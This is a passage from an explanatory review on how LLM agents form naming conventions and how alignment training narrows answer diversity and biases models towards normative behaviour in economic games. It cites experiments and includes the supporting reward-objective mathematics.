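*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) describes a version without the deletion rule. Sixteen agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash played only with their neighbours in a fixed network, and each kept a record of its last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. The payoffs were again +100 and −50, and the software shuffled the ten letters for every choice. In 2,000 prompts without any history, the model showed no measurable preference for a letter. Within about 200 encounters, half the runs were down to three letters or fewer, though only a minority had reached a single letter. In the less centralised networks, with a memory of two encounters, 99.6% of the final pairings matched. More rival letters remained in use in networks with tighter clusters.

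These results largely answer the first objection, because models can agree without the deletion rule and can fail to agree even with the rule in place.

### What recall could explain

The reply's main argument is that the literature on naming games contains no answer to copy. The ultimatum game has a known human offer, and when Flint Ashery and his co-authors informally tested models on it in early 2024, most gave published research as the basis for their choices. A model can learn from a paper on the naming game that some name will win, but not which one. This rules out the simplest kind of contamination, in which the model retrieves the winner, and the results with random strings make it even less plausible.

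A model could still recall a method for reaching agreement, and the outcome may be predetermined even when there is no correct name. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports simulated games with two words and varying numbers of players. Once a group was large enough, the same word won every time the group reached agreement. When GPT-4o groups chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs won by "African" rose from 63% in small groups to 100% in large ones. The model's own responses had determined the outcome in advance, even though no publication had specified which word should win.

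Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against a single player or a whole population. The models always answered that it was a single player. The researchers conclude that the models were probably not drawing on the naming-game literature, most of which is about populations. They add that the models in Barrie and Törnberg's probe seemed to take "globally" to mean just the two players. Some of those models' answers recommended keeping the first successful name, but an agent that did this would prevent the group from agreeing.

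This is good evidence that the models were not knowingly acting out a population experiment, at least at the start of play, but weaker evidence that they were not following a recalled rule of thumb. Agents in a classical simulation also have no information about the population, and they converge because each follows a suitable rule in its own encounters.

The rule that models recommend would not be enough to produce agreement. Under this rule, every agent repeats its name after a match and takes its partner's name after a mismatch, looking only at the latest encounter. When an M player meets a Q player, the two swap letters, so the number of M players doesn't change. A group that starts with twelve of each therefore stays that way. The second-move behaviour of Llama 3.1 is very close to this rule, so something more, such as the use of a longer history, must produce the agreement. On this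 point the calculation supports the authors.

A model could have learned that from textbooks too. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that their agents' choices fitted fictitious play, a standard learning rule in which a player counts what partners did recently and prepares for the most common choice. This rule fitted better than one based on the agent's own past rewards. But they prompted the model to use the history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed. That is nearly a description of fictitious play, so the fit may show only that the model followed instructions.

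Another argument against recall is that committed minorities could convert the rest of the group. A few stubborn agents should not have managed this if models were heading for a predetermined name, or keeping an established convention because that is the known best strategy. The reversals rule out a script that ignores the history, but not a recalled rule such as "match what your recent partners chose", which predicts a reversal once enough partners are stubborn. The share of stubborn agents needed for a reversal is more informative. A model that reproduced the published tipping experiment should have flipped at around 25%, but the actual thresholds ranged from 2% to 67%. This counts against recall of the published result, and equally against any claim that the groups behaved like human ones.

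The unprompted switch in Llama 3.1 is the strongest evidence in the reply. Every agent's memory contained only successes with Q, and the standard advice for a coordination game is to continue with what has worked, yet the group moved to M. The human findings would not lead to this switch either. It seems to reflect a preference for M strong enough to override the history.

One result in the original study complicates the idea that models learn to repeat successful choices from text about games. The researchers repeated part of their analysis with the base model of Llama 3.1, using two random strings. A preference for one string appeared by the second move, so alignment training is not needed for a bias of this kind. But after a single match on the less favoured string, the base model chose it again only 47% of the time. If the habit of repeating successful choices came directly from published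 text, the base model should have had it too, though it may have handled the prompt poorly, as base models often do.

The second objection still holds in one respect, since models may coordinate by using general knowledge about coordination. People do that too, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite evidence that economics students reach the predicted outcome of coordination games more often than other people. They describe this as a human form of data leakage.

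### Instant agreement in SILICA

In the naming-game runs of the SILICA test suite, Bin Tareaf found that conventions formed with ten of the twelve models. Six models reached one after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the study's criterion could detect it. Full records survive for five of these six, and they show agents matching in every one of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. Agents choosing at random would match one time in ten. A classical simulation, whose programmed agents have no favourite name, needed a median of 2,076 interactions to reach a convention. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the models were retrieving the convention, not negotiating one, which would have supported Barrie and Törnberg.

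The transcripts suggested another explanation. Every agent had received the ten names in the same order, and the software recorded the first name whenever it could not interpret a reply. Agents that took the first name on the list would agree at once without knowing anything about naming games. The original experiment did not have this flaw, because it shuffled the letters for each agent at every turn.

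Bin Tareaf therefore ran a control in which each agent had its own random order of names, and an unreadable reply counted as a random name. The five models still formed conventions, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. Gemma-2 needed 250 instead of 130. Qwen2.5-7B depended much more on the shared list. Its agents agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long. R1-Distill, the only model in the study trained for reasoning, was as fast as before but settled on E instead of A.

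When each agent sees the names in its own order, "take the first name" no longer leads two agents to the same choice. The five models and Gemma-2 still settled on the same name as before. If only position had mattered, the agents would have started with scattered names, and the eventual winner should have varied. The agents must therefore have favoured the name itself, and its place at the top of the list in the original runs had strengthened that preference.

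Even a moderate shared preference for one name speeds up agreement. If each agent independently picks name i with probability pᵢ, two agents match on their first encounter with probability Σpᵢ². With ten equally likely names, this is 10%. If every agent picks one particular name 60% of the time and the other nine equally often, it is about 38%, and that name accounts for nearly all the matches. The agents' memories then fill with successes using that name, and they tend to repeat it. This requires all copies of the model to share the preference, but not to have memorised the experiment.

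When the control removed the shared list order, agents did mismatch and adjust to one another, so Bin Tareaf now describes the negotiation as real and says the identical lists had hidden it. But the five models were still 16 to 28 times faster than the classical simulation because, contrary to the simplest account of emergence, they already favoured some names. The exact ratio deserves little weight, since the classical model's curve closely followed the language models' curves in the original experiment. The size of the gap therefore depends on the models and on how each study sets up its comparison. The control also changed both the list order and the treatment of unreadable replies, so their separate effects are unknown.

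In SILICA, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also differed from the human range. Bin Tareaf could estimate this threshold for seven models. For two of them it was 20%, just below the human range, and for the other five it was at least 30%. For two more models, even 40% was not enough. In one run with Qwen3-32B, six committed agents out of 24 converted the whole group in 162 interactions. The shuffled lists were a separate control, so agents in the minority runs presumably still saw the names in a common order. If the established name was also first on the list, the minority had to overcome that advantage too, and the estimated thresholds may be too high.

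### Shared preferences outside the naming game

Other experiments also find agreement that comes from preferences the copies already share. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a small model on a grid, showed each the yes-or-no states of its four neighbours and asked which state it would like. The analysis fitted the answers to

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = 2(h + Jk)

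where h is the model's own leaning towards yes, J is the influence of each neighbour, and k is the number of neighbours in the "yes" state minus the number in the "no" state. For Llama 3.1 8B at its least random setting, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. With all four neighbours at no, k is −4, and the formula still gives a 94% chance of yes. The grid looked like a group in consensus although the agents hardly influenced one another. These agents had no reward for agreeing, so the balance could be different in a naming game.

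*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people on multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. When told only to pick an option, with no mention of matching another player, the models agreed with one another more than people did, and models from the same family agreed most. When the instructions were to coordinate, the models' advantage narrowed, and people did clearly better on one of the two sets of questions. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-oss models often reasoned at length and then chose by position, for example by picking the first option in a shuffled list.

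Copies of the same recent frontier model do not always share a preference. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to signal which it is. The players have no agreed code, but the first player can instead reveal the animal for a smaller but safe reward. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, so it coordinated well with copies of itself. In a recorded game between the two models, GPT-5.2 took Gemini's light to mean the dog. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 chose the safe option in about 5% of games, down from about 75%, and switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner could learn nothing from the light.

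## How alignment training narrows the range of answers

Copies of a model can agree without influencing one another if each gives nearly the same answer every time. Alignment training tends to make answers more uniform. When the training uses a reward, this narrowing follows from the training objective, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect.

### The reward objective and its solution

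In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scoring model gives each possible answer y a number R(y), called the reward. Write p₀(y) for the probability of y before this training and p(y) for its probability afterwards. Training looks for the p that maximises

Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, which is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as the trained model's probabilities differ more from the starting model's. β sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, a model would get the highest average reward by always giving the highest-scoring answer. For this reason, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls plain reward maximisation a flawed objective for language models.

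A balancing argument gives the solution. A small increase in p(y) changes the total by R(y) − β ln[p(y) / p₀(y)] − β per unit of probability. At the maximum, this amount has to be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving some probability from one answer to another would raise the total. So R(y) − β ln[p(y) / p₀(y)] is a constant, and rearranging gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to reach the same solution.

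Suppose a starting model cooperates in 40% of its answers to a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation earns one more unit of reward than defection. The odds of cooperation start at 40 to 60, or 0.67. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by exp(2), about 7.4, which raises them to 4.9 and the share of cooperative answers to about 83%. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is exp(4), about 55, and the share rises to about 97%. Cooperation would remain the minority answer only if β were above about 2.5. In most assistants, the reward favours behaviour that people approve of, so training shifts answers in that direction.

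A modest advantage in reward produces near-unanimous answers because the trained model's probabilities depend exponentially on reward, and the objective has no term for matching the proportions in a human population. If 40% of people cooperate, the starting model in this example matched them exactly. Training removed that match even though the raters made no mistake, since they may sensibly prefer an assistant that cooperates.

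*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with such a penalty, every answer that was possible before training, including defection, keeps a probability above zero, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee helps a simulation little, because a sample of 1,000 simulated people will almost never include an answer with a probability of one in a million.

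Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, also makes answers more uniform. For a one-token answer, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 0.5, the starting model in the example would cooperate 31% of the time instead of 40%, because a lower temperature makes the more likely answer even more likely. Reward training can turn a minority answer into the majority one, which no temperature can do. For the same reason, a researcher can't undo the training by raising the temperature. At T = 2, the model that cooperates 97% of the time would still do so 86% of the time, and even a very high temperature would only bring it close to 50%.

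### Why perfect training still gives one answer

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this solution to show that, in many common settings, a model would concentrate on a single kind of answer even if training succeeded perfectly. More computing power or better optimisation would therefore not restore the variety there.

When rewards differ, training with a weak penalty produces a single peak. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, and a reward gap of only 0.1, the higher-reward answer of two that start out equally likely becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If two answers have equal rewards, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. A starting model that gives one of them 15 times as often as the other will still do so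 after training. This training therefore can't correct a starting model that under-represents an answer raters like just as much.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. They repeated the training with several values of β, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula does not fully explain this, because equal rewards should have preserved the original mixture of 1s and 2s. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the collapse to maximising average reward itself, even under idealised learning, and treats weak penalties and insufficient exploration as an incomplete explanation.

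*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* puts the blame on the penalty instead. The penalty term in the objective is equal to

β × (entropy of p) + β Σ p(y) ln p₀(y)

Entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread, so the first part favours variety. The second part favours answers that were already likely under the starting model. A single β multiplies both, so a developer can't increase the reward for variety without also strengthening the preference for those answers. The two diagnoses are compatible, because the average reward pushes the model towards the best-scoring answer while the penalty pulls it back towards a starting model that has its own biases.

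### Raters' preference for typical text

In the same way, the trained model's answers understate how much the raters disagreed. A scoring model usually converts a 60–40 majority for answer A over answer B into a reward gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the starting model also gave A 60% of the time, training with β = 0.1 would raise A's share to about 99%.

Raters also have preferences that have little to do with the quality of an answer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that raters systematically favour familiar text. The researchers call this typicality bias and consider it a basic cause of narrowing that lies in the preference data rather than the training algorithm. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to prefer the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally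 correct. Collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias, because a scoring model that estimated these preferences perfectly would reproduce it.

The effect on the trained model follows from the solution above. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's real quality Q(y) and a bonus for typicality, α ln p₀(y). Substituting this gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(Q(y) / β)

Among answers of equal quality, the typicality bonus acts like a lower temperature. If three equally good answers start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the most common answer rises to 66%. Lowering β to 0.025 raises the exponent to 5 and that answer's probability to 92%. A survey researcher would lose the less common opinions even though the raters had nothing against them.

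Some independent evidence suggests that the scoring models have such a bias. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that ten scoring models gave to single words with how often those words occur in English. More common words scored higher in all ten models on a prompt about the "best" thing, and in seven of the ten on a prompt about the "worst". The pattern remained after adjusting for how positive the words were. It may not come from the raters, however. Developers build scoring models from base models, and the paper suggests that a base model's greater exposure to common words may affect the scores.

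### The stages at which variety disappears

Reward training is only one stage of alignment, and another stage often removes more variety. Instruction tuning uses no reward, but if each prompt in its training data has only one written answer, a model that fits the data perfectly gives that answer every time.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published a copy of the model after every training stage. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions, collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, skipping instruction tuning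 and DPO. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct are trained with the same sequence of methods, so the methods alone can't explain why they lose variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think's examples came from just two other models, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's training started from the Think model after its instruction tuning, and then recovered some of the lost variety. Both lines also ended with about the same amount of variety, so broader data seems to have affected when the loss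 happened more than its final size.

RL-Zero's training removed little variety despite having no divergence penalty, but this does not necessarily contradict the formula. The rewards were mostly for solving tasks with checkable answers, not for pleasing raters, and many different answers can earn full marks. Training also seems to have stopped far from the optimum, since these models solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

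The aligned models lost much more variety in meaning than in wording. They expressed much the same content in varied vocabulary, so a researcher reading simulated interviews could easily overestimate how much the respondents differ. On some tasks, much of the loss came from removing wrong answers. This improves an assistant, but a simulated population may need wrong answers because real people make mistakes.

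Studies of other models find that variety is lost at different stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test produced answers that all had the same meaning. The same paper reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its alignment data.

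Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a steady decline instead. They asked models to choose among options in stated proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the error as the total variation distance, which is the share of answers, from 0 to 1, that would have to change to match the stated proportions. In OLMo-2, an earlier model from the same family, the error rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

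Additional training alone doesn't seem to cause the higher error. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive extra training on code had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than the base model's 0.20, while the aligned version's error was 0.54. The error also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model whose alignment included no reinforcement learning. All these comparisons used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and even the base models failed on the harder distributions.

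Alignment training does not always narrow the range of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' answers vary too much on some datasets, as GPT-3.5's did in the 11–20 game.

### How far prompts can recover the variety

Jang and colleagues studied GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in more detail. When they asked it 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of its answers. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time. When they asked it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it always chose the more likely option, A, and when they swapped the percentages, it always chose B.

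Raising the temperature could not have fixed this. On some of these tasks, the preferred option was more than a million times as likely as the runner-up (a log-probability gap of 14). Restoring a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. Of seven changes to the prompt, including worked examples and step-by-step instructions for drawing at random, the best reduced the average error from 0.52 to 0.43.

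The model did much better when asked to describe the whole distribution in a single answer, with an average error of 0.03, but the prompt had already stated the proportions. A set of 100 American opinion questions is a better test because the model had to supply the proportions itself. The error was 0.46 when Jang and colleagues used the standard method of collecting one answer from each of 100 personas, and 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o directly for the percentage of people who would choose each option.

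They also asked the same personas a sample of the questions 50 times. In 57% of the persona-question pairs, the answer never changed. A real person might be just as consistent, but each persona consisted of six demographic details that would fit many people who disagree with one another.

A survey researcher can therefore recover some of the lost variety by asking the model for percentages. This doesn't help with a simulated society, where each agent must choose before the next one can respond. Varying the wording and the order of the options restores part of the spread in individual answers.

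If a model's training has been sufficiently one-sided, it may fail to answer from the opposite side even when directly instructed to. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism, and tested them at intervals. They repeated the training for both sides of six such differences. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to. This decline came later when they answered in their own words than when they chose between two options.

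The models failed mostly because they could no longer tell which answer expressed the opposite view. Few of the failures were refusals. Dierking and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 a little extra training in matching answers to views. Its success at following instructions for either side rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers stayed mostly on the trained side. The extra training questions resembled the test prompts, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

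Commercial alignment combines many aims and is rarely this one-sided. When Horton and colleagues told aligned models to care only about their own payoff, the models followed the instruction almost perfectly, so a model can give a narrow range of answers by default and still follow an assigned persona well. The experiments by Dierking and colleagues show that a developer can't assume it will.

### Agreement and disagreement in SimBench

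Narrowing does less harm when people themselves give nearly the same answer. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, measured this with a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers from more than 130 countries. The questions cover political attitudes, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality, among other topics. For each one, a model has to predict how a described group divided among the options. The basic score is

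S = 100 × (1 − d(people, model) / d(people, uniform))

Here d is the total variation distance, and "uniform" is a guess that gives every option the same share. A perfect prediction scores 100 and the uniform guess scores 0.

Suppose that 80% of people answer yes and 20% no. The uniform guess is 0.30 away from that split. A model that predicts 70–30 is 0.10 away and scores 67, while a model that predicts 100–0 is 0.20 away and scores 33, which still beats the uniform guess. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero when a question is evenly split. If that average is also 0.30 and people split 55–45 on another question, the same overconfident prediction of 100–0 scores −50, much worse than the uniform guess.

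Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.80 out of 100. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess. Larger models generally did better, but extra reasoning before answering made little difference. Newer models may well score higher. The test covers only single multiple-choice questions, with no interaction between participants.

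To isolate the effect of alignment, the researchers compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, most of which had also been through later stages of alignment training. They grouped the questions by normalised entropy, a measure of human disagreement that is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and 1 when people divide equally among all of them. On the questions with the most agreement, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (correlation −0.942) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76–24. When people were more divided than that, the base models simulated them better.

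Hu and colleagues then estimated how much of tuning's effect came from the loss of variety. Tuned models' predictions had a normalised entropy about 0.11 lower than those of base models, and lower entropy was associated with lower scores. From these two relationships, they estimated that the loss of variety reduced scores by 1.74 points. With entropy held constant, tuning added 6.46 points, so the net gain was 4.72. The researchers attribute the 6.46-point gain mainly to better instruction following. That is plausible, but the calculation did not include a measure of instruction following, and that figure covers every effect of tuning except the one through entropy.

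They also took base models' predictions from the probability of each option as the next token, but asked tuned models to state percentages. When they used token probabilities for tuned models too, the scores fell sharply, in many cases to far below zero. Part of the apparent benefit of tuning may therefore come from asking for percentages, a task that suits tuned models. The net gain of 4.72 points applies to researchers who ask for a distribution. Those who collect one answer per persona, as most simulations do, will probably get a less favourable result, which is consistent with the survey experiment by Jang and colleagues.

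The scores for OLMo-2 show how much the outcome depends on a model's size.

| Parameters | Base model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32 billion | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

In the smallest model, each stage made the predictions worse. In the two larger models, DPO reversed most of the decline from the previous stage or more than made up for it. A stage that reduces variety can still improve a simulation if it also makes the model better at the task.

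The cause of alignment's effect on divided questions is less certain than the effect itself. Hu and colleagues explain it with a standard distinction between two ways of measuring divergence. Ordinary text training penalises a model for giving low probability to anything in the data, which encourages it to cover every common answer. Reinforcement learning penalises it for producing answers that are unlikely under the target distribution, so it can do well by concentrating on just one of the likely answers.

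GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. The choice of measure matters when a model is too simple to match its target, as when one bell curve has to approximate two peaks. A flexible model can match the target under either measure, so if its answers are still narrow, the target itself had only one peak. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, also cautions that the usual intuition assumes a model with a single peak. But real models are not perfectly flexible, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β will drive a model towards narrow answers when it can't represent the ideal solution exactly. Both explanations predict worse results on divided questions, so SimBench results can't show which is correct.

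Further training doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. Centaur and its smaller version, Minitaur, are Llama 3.1 base models that researchers trained further on human choices from a large collection of psychology experiments. On SimBench, Minitaur, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.50, compared with 4.12 for its base model and −0.15 for the ordinary aligned version. Centaur, with 70 billion, scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for its base model and 16.56 for the aligned version. Like base models, and unlike aligned ones, Centaur and Minitaur did better on questions where people disagreed.

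## How alignment training favours approved behaviour over observed behaviour

When a model's answers narrow, alignment training also influences which answer remains. Training with a reward makes an answer more likely if raters approve of it, regardless of how many people would act that way. Raters have little reason to prefer replies in which an assistant bluffs, holds a grudge or gives up money to hurt another player. People do all of these things in experiments, so a simulated participant that rarely does them has a normative bias.

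### Fairness and textbook rationality

Raters may approve of an answer because it is fair or because it is correct by textbook standards. In several common games, the fair choice is the opposite of the textbook choice.

| Game | Fair or cooperative choice | Selfish textbook choice | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate 20% to 50% of the time |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | Offer half | Offer next to nothing | Offer 40% |
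| Dictator game | Give half | Give nothing | Give 28% |
| Public goods game | Contribute everything | Contribute nothing | About half at first, 15% by round ten |

The human average lies between the two choices in every row, so a model can err in either direction. A model that mixes the two standards could also match the average by accident. If half of the simulated dictators split the money equally and the rest kept it all, they would give away 25% on average, close to the human figure, but they would split it equally three times as often as people do.

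Revenge is a different case because it goes against both standards. In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses 20 points out of 100 gives them up to deny the proposer 80. Under classical theory, the responder should accept, and an agreeable assistant would probably accept too. Three of the four models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* would accept smaller offers than people do, and either standard could explain that.

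### Early findings of excess cooperation

Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, found that GPT-3.5 played less selfishly than people in both the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game. Their conclusion that the model reproduced human tendencies towards fairness and cooperation is generous, because the model exaggerated those tendencies.

In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had three models play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They first checked that the models could answer questions about the rules and the history of play. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in published experiments and were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. All three were aligned, so alignment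 training doesn't always make a model forgiving.

GPT-4 is another early exception to the pattern of excess kindness. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), it never cooperated again after the other player defected once.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with published data on people who played 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% of the time when partners changed. In both settings, Qwen 2.5 always cooperated, and Gemma and Falcon cooperated more than 87% of the time. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, the opposite of what people did. This evidence is weak because it comes from a high-school project without significance tests. The prompt also listed the cooperative option first, so some of the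 cooperation may be a preference for the first option.

Personas don't always remove the tendency towards moderation. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,700 ultimatum games in which six models played greedy, fair or selfless characters and could make up to five offers. Greedy proposers were expected to keep at least 70% of the money and selfless ones at most 30%. The models almost always chose a strategy that suited the character, but greedy players kept less than expected and selfless players kept more. The researchers suspect that preference training tempers extreme behaviour. If so, it pulls models towards an even split, since a general pull towards generosity would not have made selfless players keep more. However, the researchers set the expected shares by judgement, drawing on earlier literature,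 and real people with these characters might not meet them either.

None of these studies compares the same model before and after alignment training, so the excess cooperation could have come from the original training text.

### Base and aligned models as predictors of human decisions

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of open-weight models from 23 families predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of multi-round game. Each pair consisted of a base model and an aligned model from the same developer, and the largest models had 72 billion parameters.

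In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value with each round, and the person accepts or rejects each offer. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale describes products of varying quality over 20 rounds, and the person decides whether to buy. In the negotiation game, the players negotiate the price of a single item, and the person can also leave to deal with someone else. The matrix games are ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In all four, people played against language models or strategies derived from one, without knowing this for certain.

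For each decision, a model received the rules, the person's role and the history of the game so far. The prompt ended with an unfinished line of structured text, so that the next token would be the decision. The researchers read off the probability of each possible decision and rescaled these to add up to 1. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.54/0.90, or 60%. They calculated the correlation between the predicted probabilities and the actual decisions, coded as 1 or 0. Within each pair, the model with the higher correlation won.

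| Game | Human decisions | Wins for base models | Wins for aligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| All | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The overall ratio of 9.7 to 1 covers 235 of the 480 possible comparisons. Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair if either model gave, on average, less than 80% of its probability to recognisable decisions, or if both models predicted poorly. Without these exclusions, base models won 380 to 100, a smaller but still large advantage. The reported significance level (p < 10⁻⁴⁰) overstates the certainty because its calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, and many of the models are closely related. Qwen models, for example, make up 32 of the 120 pairs. But base models won most comparisons within each of the seven largest model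 families, including all 17 among Llama models.

The format of the prompt may account for some of the base models' advantage, but most of it remains when both models receive the same format. The main comparison gave each model its usual format, which is plain text for base models and text with special markers separating the user's words from the assistant's for aligned models. Base models won 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the aligned model's format, which the base models had never trained on.

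Rewording the task made little difference. Across the ten prompts that worked well enough to compare in the bargaining and negotiation games, base models predicted decisions better than aligned models in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 105 to 3 when researchers asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, and 100 to 6 when the prompt described a selfish player. Aligned models were therefore still the worse predictors when explicitly asked for realistic or selfish behaviour.

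The correlations were modest, and only four of the comparisons included a model that reached 0.5. But individual decisions are hard to predict even when their exact probabilities are known. If people accept half of the offers with a probability of 70% and the other half with 30%, a model that predicted these probabilities exactly would have a correlation of only 0.4.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether a model predicts too much cooperation overall. It rises when the model gives higher probabilities of acceptance in the cases where people did accept, and it would stay the same if every prediction were 20 points too high. The 213 wins alone therefore don't show that aligned models overestimated people's kindness.

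In the bargaining game, the predictions of the aligned version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of −0.27 with people's decisions, compared with 0.39 for the base version. The aligned version tended to assign a higher probability to acceptance when people refused. A uniform lean towards agreement would not normally produce a negative correlation, so alignment training must have changed how the model responded to the offers or to the history. Shapira and colleagues attribute the poorer predictions to reciprocity, retaliation and concern for reputation, which people show in repeated play but raters would not endorse. This explanation is plausible, but they leave open which features of repeated play give base models their advantage.

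Base models' better predictions may not make them better simulated participants, because every prediction in these tests started from a real person's history. In a simulation, the model would have to produce the history itself, and early errors could affect everything that followed. Base models also depended on the prompt's structured ending. With a looser ending, the probability they gave to recognisable decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%.

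### Where aligned models predict better

The advantage reversed when there was no history of play. Shapira and colleagues tested 71 pairs of models on 2,416 one-shot games of twelve types, with about 93,000 human decisions. Aligned models won 57 to 14 (4.1 to 1) and led in all twelve types. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, they won 62 to 28 (2.2 to 1). A typical question offers a choice between a 60% chance of $10, otherwise $2, and an 80% chance of $7, otherwise $1.

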